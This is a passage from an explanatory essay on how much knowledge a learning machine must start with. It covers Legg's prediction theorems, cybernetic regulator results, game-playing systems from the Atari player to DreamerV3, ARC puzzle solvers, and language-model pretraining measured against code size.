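The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting for programs to print another digit. Some programs never will, and no general method can identify them all, so a predictor that waited for every program would never finish. For n = 1,000, the count takes up about 1,020 bits, which is nearly all of the part that grows with n.

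The count is a fact about computation and would be the same in any world. Legg's lower limit doesn't depend on this construction, so another predictor might use its bits differently. But the construction is enough to show that the bits don't have to describe the learner's world.

### A small predictor in a complicated world

A learner can be much smaller than its world, as a predictor for repeating strings shows. At each step, the predictor finds the shortest repeat length that fits all the digits so far and predicts the digit that appeared one repeat length earlier. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) estimate that the shortest programs for simple transformations are around 100 to 500 bits long, and this predictor should be about that size.

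Suppose the predictor's world is a random block of a million binary digits, repeated forever. During the first copy, the predictor can only guess, and it gets about half a million digits wrong. The true repeat length starts to fit when the second copy begins. After 20 digits of that copy, the chance that any shorter repeat length still fits is about one in a million. After two full copies, the predictor can't make another mistake.

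The world's description is about a million bits long, and a 500-bit program is at most 0.05 percent of that. The predictor had to get the rest from experience, because it could not have guessed a random block before seeing it. A camera sending a million bits a second would deliver the whole block in one second.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same result for Solomonoff's ideal learner, using the example of an image of about a million bits shown repeatedly. The limit on the learner's future errors is proportional to the million bits before the first viewing and falls to a small constant after it, because "show the same image again" then describes everything that follows.

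The small predictor can learn only a narrow range of patterns. It can't learn the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1…, in which each run of zeros is one digit longer than the last, although a few lines of code can generate it. Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor that can learn every kind of pattern up to a given complexity. But one kind of pattern can contain an enormous amount of detail without requiring a longer predictor.

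Much of the real world stays the same, even though it doesn't repeat a single block over and over. A street usually has the same houses tomorrow as today, so a learner that can store what it sees has to learn their positions only once.

### Worlds that really do need a large learner

Legg also proved a result that fits the rich-start view better. For every n, there is a single sequence, describable in about n bits, that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn to predict. In a world that produced such a sequence, a learner would have to start with about as much complexity as the world contains.

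Legg constructs the sequence by combining all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then chooses the sequence that this combined predictor gets wrong at every step. This means that at every step, the short predictor with the best record makes another mistake. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, each of them keeps making mistakes forever.

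But these sequences are extremely hard to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some point on. For the 300th digit, the limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a program could simulate the source of a camera's pictures within this limit, the short predictor could learn to predict them.

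However, the short predictor is too slow to use in practice. Given n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After only 100 digits, a single prediction takes about 6 × 10^60 steps.

Legg adds that a version of his theorem still holds when the measure of complexity includes computing time. A program can run a copy of the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, and reversing a digit takes almost no time. Any predictor with a time limit will therefore fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor takes to make its guesses. An opponent who had the learner's code could produce such a sequence, unlike a physical process such as an apple falling.

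### Predictors that nobody can prove to be good

Another of Legg's theorems gives some support to the view that a seed is hard to build. Once n is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, although such predictors exist. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system and computer.

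To see why, suppose such proofs existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that shows some predictor to be good enough, and print that predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number 1,000,000, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But by Legg's main theorem, no predictor that good has a description much shorter than a million bits. Such proofs therefore can't exist.

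Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Turing expected the same of child machines. But the theorem doesn't show that the experiments would be expensive, and it again concerns predictors that can learn everything up to a certain complexity. People can test a seed AI on the kind of world it is meant for without proving anything about other kinds.

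### No free lunch

Marcus used Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem to argue that every learner needs a bias. Lattimore and Hutter state a simple version of the theorem, in which each item in a finite set is labelled 0 or 1 and every possible labelling is equally likely. The learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. Its expected error rate on those guesses is exactly one half, whatever method it uses. The learner with twenty yes-or-no features had this problem.

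Lattimore and Hutter reject the assumption that all labellings are equally likely, because almost all of them are noise. There are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 items, and fewer than one in a million of these has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of labels. Averaging a method's performance over all labellings therefore mostly measures how well it predicts coin tosses. Lattimore and Hutter propose giving more weight to labellings with short descriptions. This is also a bias, but it doesn't favour any particular subject or kind of pattern.

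They call their first result with this weighting "extremely weak", since it shows only that some method does better than guessing, perhaps by a tiny margin. Their second result is more useful. They consider a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If it sees the labels of a small random sample, its error rate on the other items is at most roughly

2 × (length of the true rule in bits) / (number of examples).

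If a learner sees the labels of a random tenth of a million items, and a 1,000-bit rule determines all the labels, the learner gets at most about 2 percent of the other items wrong. If the labels are random, a rule that produces them is about a million bits long, and the formula gives no useful limit.

The examples also have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. The first eight are all labelled 0, so the simplest rule for a learner that sees only those is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random sample would probably have revealed the true rule. A seed AI whose early examples all come from one narrow setting could go wrong in the same way, however good its bias.

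A builder can write a preference for simple rules in a few lines, so the theorem does not rule out a small core. Practical learners can only approximate this preference, and it helps only if the world has structure. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that image compressors that look for simple repeated patterns work especially well on pictures of natural scenery. Nobody can prove that such patterns will continue without assuming that the future will resemble the past, but a learner with much built-in knowledge depends on that assumption too.

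### Does a regulator have to contain a model?

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, also seem to favour a rich start. The first is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It applies to regulators. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes within bounds, such as a thermostat or a pilot. Suppose a regulator faces 100 possible disturbances, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each of them. With only 10 responses, it can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 10. To guarantee a single good outcome, it needs at least 100 responses.

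The world can disturb a machine in a vast number of ways, so a capable machine needs a vast number of responses, but it can learn many of them before it has to use them. Even a short program can have many possible responses. A one-line program that prints back any 64-digit binary number has more than 10^19.

The second result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which set out to show that controlling a system requires modelling it. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's path, the wind and the hunter's posture vary, and the hunter's brain has to respond so that the shot hits. Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable. They prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators always takes the same action in the same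 state of the system.

Their proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes different actions in the same state of the system, with different results. Always choosing the action with the more common result would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator wasn't the best possible. If several actions have the same result, the regulator can be made simpler by always using one of them. Its actions then depend only on the state of the system.

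This is a very weak sense of "model". A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees has a fixed action for each temperature, although it stores only one number. A regulator can use the same action for millions of different states. The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on how long a regulator's program must be, or on how much of the world it must describe.

Conant and Ashby's theorem also applies to the finished regulator. They say that the model could have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", and they infer that a brain, to be successful and efficient, must form models of its surroundings as it learns. They would therefore expect a successful small learner to end up with a good model.

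Conant and Ashby also describe how a regulator can work without information about what is disturbing the system. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, whatever caused the cooling. This is control by error, because the blood has to cool before the brain responds. The cow also senses cold air on its skin and starts producing heat before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby consider control by error inferior because it can never remove all the variation. It may be the only kind available to a learner that doesn't yet know the causes, and it works only if the first errors aren't fatal.

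### Time, data and mistakes that can't be undone

Most of these theorems ignore computing time. Levin complexity accounts for it by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. A program that runs a million times longer therefore counts as only about 20 bits more complex, although anyone building the learner would still need a million times more computing time to run it.

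Some practical methods capture part of the ideal. Rathmanner and Hutter describe one called context tree weighting, which combines the predictions of a huge number of simple models. Each model predicts the next digit from the last few, and may use more digits in some situations than in others. There are 458,330 such models that use at most the last five digits, and the number roughly squares with each extra digit. The method stores them all in a single tree and computes their exact weighted average. So a short program can sometimes average over an enormous number of explanations with little computation. But a version limited to the last five digits can't learn a pattern that depends on the sixth digit back.

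Leaving out hypotheses also weakens the guarantees. The error bounds assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, and Legg and colleagues warn that this kind of learning can fail badly when it isn't. Solomonoff's method avoids the problem for any computable world by including every program. A practical learner can't do that, so its builders have to choose which hypotheses to include, and knowledge of the world may help them a great deal.

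The theorems prove little about how well a predictor does with limited data. By Legg's definition, a predictor that makes mistakes for the first 10^100 digits and none afterwards has learned the sequence. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error, but not when the errors happen. It also gives every digit equal weight, whether the digit describes a flickering leaf or the edge of a cliff.

Legg and colleagues extend the guarantee to decisions that carry different losses, but they assume that the loss from each decision has an upper limit and that observations keep coming whatever the learner decides. A real machine's actions affect what it observes next, and some actions can destroy the machine.

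Suppose a machine has to choose between two switches ten times, and each time one of them would destroy it. If nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes them, its chance of surviving all ten choices is 1/1,024, however well it learns. Ten built-in bits specifying the safe switches would guarantee that it survives. Under the error bound, those ten bits would save it at most ten mistakes.

Danger is therefore a good reason to build some knowledge into a seed, but the amount depends on how many separate dangers come without warning. A thousand choices of this kind would require 1,000 bits, a tiny part of what a capable machine eventually has to know. Many dangers give some warning. For example, a machine that has fallen off a low step has evidence about cliffs.

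## Machines that learned games and puzzles with little built in

The theorems do not establish how well a real learner does with limited data and computing time. Games and puzzles are useful for studying this, because researchers know what they built into a program and can count every hour it practises.

### The Atari player

In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen, the score and a list of possible joystick moves. For each move, a neural network estimated how many points the program would eventually collect if it made that move and then played as well as it could. The program compared these estimates with what happened and adjusted the network's weights. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program reached human level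 or better in 29 of the games.

The designers built in very little. The network was convolutional, so it could recognise a shape anywhere on the screen. But Marcus notes that they gave it no rules, no description of any particular game, no artificially altered training data and no method for searching ahead. It also started from scratch with each new game. Learning can therefore begin without much built-in knowledge, at least in a world this small.

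However, the program learned very slowly. It practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours, and went over each frame about eight more times. The professional player it competed with had about two hours of practice per game. Lake and colleagues illustrate the difference with Frostbite, in which the player jumps across moving ice floes to build an igloo and must get inside before time runs out, while avoiding bears and cold water. After 924 hours, the program scored less than 10 percent of what the professional did.

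Improved versions reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score. The first of these scored under 3.5 percent after two hours, 19 percent after 116 hours and 46 percent after 231 hours, while random moves score about 1.5 percent. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, practised for up to 20 minutes, and then scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single games. The professional averaged 4,335 over 30 games.

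A reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while the machine starts with nothing. A 25-year-old has been awake for about 146,000 hours, compared with the machine's 924 hours of play. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that people learn new tasks quickly because they never start from scratch. They leave open how much of this head start is inborn. Frostbite is therefore good evidence for Lenat's claim that knowledge speeds up learning, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge a learner must have at the start.

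The score also helped the program learn. Frostbite awards points for each active ice floe, which leads the player step by step towards a finished igloo. Montezuma's Revenge awards points much more rarely, and Tomasik notes that the 2015 program made no progress in it. Researchers later got better results by adding a form of "curiosity" that encouraged exploration.

### What AlphaZero did not have to learn

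DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used none. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, more than a person playing ten games a day could play in 1,300 years. It then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

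In these programs, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search then follows the suggestions several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program trains the network to suggest the moves the search found and to predict the winner of the game, which makes the next search better.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, but Marcus lists what its programmers built in: the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search, and convolutional layers with settings suited to Go. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing, but left this out for chess, where it is false. Each trained program could play only one game on one size of board.

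These built-in parts are arguably tiny compared with what the program learned. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a tree search is a short piece of code. The network has tens of millions of weights, which began as random numbers and came to encode better play than any human's.

But the reply depends on how one measures what the program learned. AlphaZero's only experience was of games it had generated from the rules. The inequality for learned states therefore implies that its weights contain no information about Go that wasn't already in the code, though the program did an enormous amount of computation with that information. The Atari player wasn't given the rules, so it had to get its information about Frostbite from the screen and the score. AlphaZero is impressive evidence that a short program can become very skilful through computation, but the Atari player is a better test of learning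 about an unfamiliar world.

DeepMind later shortened Marcus's list. MuZero, published in 2020, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions, rather than the rules, to search ahead. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same basic design also learned the Atari games. Marcus had expected a program for both kinds of game to need more built-in machinery than a program for either. MuZero needed the tree search that the Atari player had lacked, but less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. Its programmers still supplied the board layout and the legal moves in the current position.

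### Architecture or a simple world?

Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's results supported his side of the dispute with Hanson about architecture. In a 2016 passage that Tomasik quotes, he pointed out that a single program had learned dozens of Atari games, so DeepMind hadn't needed experts on each one. It was easier to recreate their expertise from scratch. He made the same point about AlphaGo. Other developers had spent years refining their Go programs, and as far as he knew, DeepMind had overtaken them using very few of their refinements. It reused the well-known idea of tree search but didn't need to trade with anyone for the details.

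Tomasik agrees that a general tool can sometimes make many specialised ones obsolete at once, but notes that few people had tried hard to write programs for most Atari games. The 2015 program played Ms. Pac-Man below human level, and in 2017 Microsoft researchers beat the game by concentrating on it alone.

Tomasik thinks DeepMind could do without outside help in Go mainly because Go is a simple world. A program can see the whole board and consider every legal move. In the real world, there are more ways to print a string of fewer than 50 letters than there are atoms in the observable universe. He expects real-world AI systems to keep relying on outside services such as Google search, because no simple system on a few machines could reproduce their data and fine-tuning.

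AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's case by learning without human games and playing better than the versions that had used them. But it could do without those games only because it had the exact rules of Go and could generate its own games by playing itself. No set of rules generates the contents of the web, so Tomasik's objection still applies to tasks that depend on many particular facts.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

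Minecraft is more complicated than Go. Its world is large and three-dimensional, it can differ from game to game, and the player sees only a small part of it at a time. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig for the diamond with an iron pickaxe. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their program DreamerV3 was the first to do this without human examples or a planned series of lessons. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will follow each action, then practises on sequences the model generates.

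The program found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about eight weeks of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. The designers helped by rewarding it for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond and by letting it make a tool with a single command. They also made blocks break faster, because a program that begins with random actions rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. The milestones make up much of the procedure for getting a diamond, but the program still had to discover how to reach each of them.

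Hafner's group also built a successor, Dreamer 4, that didn't play the game at all during training. It needed about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to learn its model, and then practised inside the model instead of making millions of trials in the game. It got a diamond in fewer than one game in a hundred, using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

### Chollet's accounting

These systems are hard to compare because each had different amounts of built-in help and practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill with either. He imagines a program that stores the right action for a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, such a program could master any video game, but it would fail wherever the most similar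 stored situation was a bad guide. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, less skilled players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In outline, a system's score on a task is

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

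averaged over a range of tasks.

S is the shortest program that does the task well enough. The priors are the share of S that the system starts with, calculated with the same formula as the share of a world model that a seed supplies. Experience is the total relevant new information that the system receives during training, also as a fraction of K(S). Repeating a lesson adds nothing once the system has absorbed it, but if a slow learner needs the same lesson many times, each repetition counts. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of S that someone would still have to work out if they already had the starting program and the simplest solution to the training examples.

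The formula adds priors and experience, so a system doesn't score higher just for starting with less built in. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. One starts with 40 percent of the solution and gets 20 percent from experience, while the other starts with 10 percent and gets 50 percent from experience. They have the same score because each used 60 percent in total.

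Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K. The formula also leaves out computing time, though Chollet mentions that it could be added. This omission matters a great deal for AlphaZero. Given the rules, perfect play in Go or chess has a very short description, so the starting program already contains nearly the whole solution in Chollet's sense. Its generalization difficulty is close to zero, and so is its score. The low score is consistent with the designers having supplied all the information, though it seems harsh for a program that plays so well.

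### The ARC puzzles

Since nobody can measure priors exactly, Chollet made a test that assumes very few of them. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a green line has to grow until it meets a red line, turning when it hits a wall. An answer counts only if the grid is the right size and every cell has the right colour.

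Each puzzle has its own rule, and a secret test set makes it harder for developers to prepare. The puzzles assume only the kind of core knowledge Spelke describes, which Chollet thinks designers of general AI should build in.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without prior training.

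### CompressARC

The smallest of the recent solvers learns from one puzzle at a time. In a grid with ten possible colours, each cell takes about 3.3 bits, so a typical grid of 9 by 10 cells takes about 300 bits. A puzzle with three pairs of example grids and one new grid therefore gives the solver about 2,100 bits. From these it has to work out the answer grid, about another 300 bits, without a mistake.

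Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treat this as a compression problem. They expect the shortest program that reproduces the known grids to also fill in the missing one correctly. Searching all programs would take far too long, so their solver, CompressARC, searches the possible settings of one small neural network. The network turns an array of random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the answer.

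Training keeps two bit counts low: the number of bits needed to describe how the array differs from ordinary noise, and the number needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Errors on the missing grid aren't counted, so the network can fill it in using whatever pattern explains the others. CompressARC gives its answer after 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

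This approach assumes that simpler rules are more likely to be right, and Chollet's 2019 paper gives an example of how that assumption can fail. Suppose a learner knows that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The very short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both examples, but it gets the next number, −0.1, wrong, because its label is "true". A learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. CompressARC's results suggest that the assumption works for some ARC puzzles, though the approach still fails on four out of five.

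CompressARC had no pretraining, but its designers built a lot into it. If the grids are rotated, their colours swapped or the examples reordered, the network's output changes in the matching way, so it treats all these versions of a puzzle alike. The network also has operations for shifting a pattern by one cell, adding up values along a row and carrying the largest value so far across the grid. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help design the network, although CompressARC never trains on them.

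A more ordinary image network, trained only on the examples in each puzzle, solved 0.75 percent, so the special design and the compression method together account for nearly all of CompressARC's success. Liao and Gu also list a brute-force search through possible rules that solved 40 percent of a private test set with no training, though a program that needs no training can still depend heavily on what people wrote into it.

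CompressARC's designers put their knowledge into the code that determines how its parameters work together, so counting the parameters doesn't measure that built-in knowledge. The 76,000 parameters start out random, and CompressARC learns their values separately for each puzzle.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Because it uses the same weights each time, it can do a long calculation with a small network.

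Chollet and colleagues group this model with CompressARC as a method without pretraining. It learns from many ARC puzzles, though it doesn't start from a network trained on text or photographs. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained it on about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated, reflected or shifted. These copies contain no new evidence about the hidden rules, but they teach the network that colour and orientation usually don't matter. CompressARC has that knowledge in its design. People supplied it in both cases, so it should count as built in even when it is supplied through training data.

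Training on other puzzles seems to have helped the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the earlier model on which Jolicoeur-Martineau built. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on ARC data, while a version that the ARC Prize team trained on the test puzzles alone scored 31 percent.

Systems with more knowledge and data did better on the harder puzzles. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each. It used a pretrained model, many artificial puzzles and further training during the test. A commercial language model with an added procedure for checking and revising its answers scored 54 percent at $31 a puzzle. Some of these scores come from different test sets, but the gaps are large.

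### Format, score and retries

All these systems had a fixed format, a clear measure of success and the chance to fail safely.

| System | What arrived in a ready-made format | What it learned from | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player | Pixels and a list of joystick moves | Points in the game | 924 hours per game |
| AlphaGo Zero | The board, the rules and the legal moves | Wins and losses | 4.9 million games in three days |
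| DreamerV3 | Images, inventory counts and a list of actions | Rewards for twelve milestones | 100 million steps |
| CompressARC | Coloured grids in matched pairs | The length of its description of the puzzle | One puzzle at a time |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Coloured grids in matched pairs | Known answers | Many puzzles and their altered copies |

The format counts as built-in knowledge when designers write it into the starting program. It may take up very little space, since a list of joystick moves needs only a few hundred bits. But it can remove much of the difficulty of working out what matters, which defenders of the rich start emphasise. A Go program doesn't have to discover that a stone's position matters and its shine doesn't, and an ARC solver doesn't have to find the grid in a photograph of a cluttered desk. The Atari player and DreamerV3 had less of this help because they had to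 find the important objects in images.

Whether the score counts as built-in knowledge depends on the game. Every learner needs some goal, and Chollet treats the scoring rule as part of the task rather than part of the system. That seems right for Go, where the result is only a win or a loss at the end of the game. But points for each ice floe, or for each of twelve milestones, also guide the learner toward the goal. Hafner and colleagues chose the milestones, so these should count as knowledge that the designers supplied. For Frostbite, DeepMind used the scoring system that the game's makers had already written for human players.

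Safe retries can replace built-in knowledge, but they don't count as built-in knowledge themselves because they are a property of the surroundings. The machine that faced ten choices between a safe switch and a deadly one had almost no chance of surviving without ten built-in bits. If it could restart after each death and remember what had happened, it would learn the safe sequence after at most ten deaths. The Atari player played Frostbite for 924 hours, equivalent to about 11,000 five-minute games, and falling into the water did it no lasting harm.

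Chollet suggests that a fuller measure of intelligence could include risk, because the quickest way to learn may also be dangerous. A learner with a good model of its environment can do some of its risky practice there, as the Dreamer programs do. To build the model, it first needs enough safe experience of its own or recordings of someone else's.

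## Language models: short code trained on a vast record of the world

Language models learn from far more recorded human experience than any game-playing program does. During pretraining, the program reads text, guesses each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its weights after each guess. Nobody has to supply a simulator or a scoring system. The resulting models can write software, translate text, and play games they have never seen, so they are the best available test of how much a broadly capable learner has to start with.

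### Code, weights and text in bytes

People who follow the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky have asked how a learning system's source code compares in size with what it learns. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the weights and the training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the smaller model has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at the usual 2 bytes each.

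The main training text consists of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. The raw text is about the same size, because English averages roughly four characters per token. Two later training phases add only about 150 billion tokens.

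Olmo's code is spread over several packages, so a more compact program gives a clearer figure. Nanochat, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote to build a small ChatGPT-style model from scratch, has around 8,000 lines, including the training code and the web page for chatting (Willison, 2025). At 40 characters a line, that is about 320 kilobytes. Nanochat trains much smaller models than Olmo, but the code for a larger network of the same kind needn't be much longer, since a builder can add layers by changing a number.

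| Part | Size | Multiple of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Training code (nanochat) | 0.32 MB | 1 |
| Weights (Olmo 3, 7 billion) | 14 GB | 44,000 |
| Main training text (Olmo 3) | 23.7 TB | 74 million |

File sizes are only upper limits on description length. Engineers often shrink a model's weights to a quarter of their size with little loss of performance, and could perhaps go much further. But even if they shrank Olmo's weights a hundredfold, to 140 megabytes, the weights would still be more than 400 times as large as the code. Nanochat also relies on PyTorch, a far larger library, but PyTorch is general code for running neural networks and contains almost nothing about the world. The random starting weights add almost nothing to the description length, because a short program can generate them from a single number.

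The starting program therefore amounts to a small fraction of one percent of the world model it ends up with. The inequality for learned states implies that nearly all the model's information about the world came from the text.

The model can't have stored most of that text. Its weights have room for about one bit per 50 tokens, which is nine or ten bits for a 500-token page. It has to keep mainly what many pages have in common and facts that appear often.

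### Two readings of pretraining

On the small-core reading, these figures mean that nobody has to write the knowledge into the program. Lenat's team entered Cyc's axioms by hand, including the fact that people have to be awake to eat, but nanochat's code has no such entries. A language model learns facts like this because they help it predict the next token.

Defenders of the rich start can reply that people had already done the hard part. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* opens with an ant whose winding path across a beach reflects the shape of the beach rather than any complexity in the ant. A language model is like the ant, and its beach is a huge collection of texts. People are like ants too, in that they move through the world and write about it, and the model learns from what they wrote.

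The people who wrote the training text had already divided the world into objects, causes and intentions, named them, and left out most of what didn't matter. Unlike a camera image, a sentence about a falling apple already picks out the apple and the fall. On this view, the machine can learn usefully for itself only once it has absorbed these people's interpretation of the world.

Even so, text is experience, not part of the starting program. If we counted it as built in, we would have to count a child's schooling as built in too. Olmo is therefore evidence against the claim that a learner needs rich content to begin, and against Lenat's expectation that a machine would need a lot of hand-entered knowledge before it could learn from text. But it doesn't show that an equally small program could learn as much from raw sensation. The vision networks that learned to recognise objects from a simulated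 chick's point of view are better evidence for that, though their world contained only one object.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much easier pretraining makes later tasks. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. They then measure how much shorter the program can be when it can use a model's weights, which don't count toward its length. The difference is the information the model contains about the task. As with any description length, they could only find upper limits on these lengths, which they did by looking for short programs that worked. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some a few training examples and some a small set of changes to the weights.

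The tests covered school mathematics, translation and following instructions, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could also do well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. Further training on tasks and instructions shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude.

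This fits Lenat's claim that new knowledge is easy to add once a system knows a lot. However, the researchers count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A 151-kilobyte addition is short but could still be hard to find, like the combination of a safe.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Pretrained models can also learn a task from examples without any change to their weights. The user puts the examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. In 2020, OpenAI tested this with GPT-3, an early large language model, by inserting random punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asking for the original. GPT-3 got about 8 percent right with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example, and 67 percent with a hundred examples.

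Nobody had programmed this ability. In *scaling hypothesis*, Gwern argues that GPT-3 knew more facts than its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, and had also learned how to learn. This ability fits Lenat's expectation that a system learns faster the more it knows. A network with random weights can't learn anything from a hundred examples in its prompt.

But the useful knowledge may be about patterns in general rather than about the world. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a mechanism called an induction head. When a token appears again, this part of the network finds its previous appearance and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If "Dursley" has followed "Mr" once, the model becomes more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr".

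In the models Olsson's group studied, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the models became much better at using earlier text at the same time. That is less than a thousandth of Olmo's training text. So a model can acquire a general way of learning from its prompt long before it has absorbed most of its facts. More knowledge still helps with harder tasks. A model can't pick up a translation style from two examples, for instance, unless it has already learned both languages.

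### Less text, artificial text and self-play

If a learner needs most of the world's writing before it can do anything useful, models trained on much less text should fail. The BabyLM challenge, which language researchers started in 2023, limits participants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child might hear by age thirteen, and Olmo's training text is about 45,000 times as long.

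The organisers tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and whether they could learn to answer questions about a text. The best entries in 2023 did better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many participants presented simple text first to imitate childhood, but this mostly brought little or no benefit, and better network designs helped more.

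Models did much worse on a test of basic knowledge about the world, which the organisers added in 2024. The model must choose which of two situations fits a sentence, using knowledge of things such as space, physical objects and social relations. The organisers' reference models got about half the answers right, as they would by guessing. A short program can therefore learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it seems to need far more text to learn about the world.

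Children manage with less text because they also see, touch and act, and perhaps because they start with useful biases. BabyLM doesn't separate these explanations. Participants could also train on the same words many times, until the 2025 challenge rules capped training at ten passes.

Artificial data remove people's knowledge from the text more cleanly. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues trained networks briefly on formal languages, which are strings of symbols that follow exact rules, and then on ordinary text. In one of these languages, several kinds of brackets have to close in the right order. The strings contain nothing about the world. Even so, a network with a billion weights needed a third less text to reach the same accuracy as one trained only on ordinary text, and it generalised better on tests of grammar.

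Peter Bloem went further in the same year and trained models on random data that he had passed through randomly chosen networks. The models could then pick up patterns in real data from their prompts, although they had never seen any in training. Larger models did this better, and further training on real data went faster than starting from scratch.

Bloem justified the method with Solomonoff's theory, since training on the output of random programs teaches a model to expect simple patterns. His results support the small core more directly than Olmo does, because a short program can generate all the training data, and the data contains nothing that people have already worked out. But the results only show that this training gives a model a head start on later learning. Neither group produced a model that contained facts about police or peanut butter without training on text about them, and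 the inequality for learned states rules that out.

Self-play can mislead people about how much data a language model needs. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented their Absolute Zero system as learning to reason with "zero data". One model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. The puzzles involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. The system checks the answers by running the code. The model also earns a reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time, which keeps them at a useful level of difficulty.

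"Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data" reports that further training without examples of human reasoning raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 40.2 to 50.4 percent on a set of programming and mathematics tests. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had already been trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, so the "zero" in the title refers only to data added afterwards.

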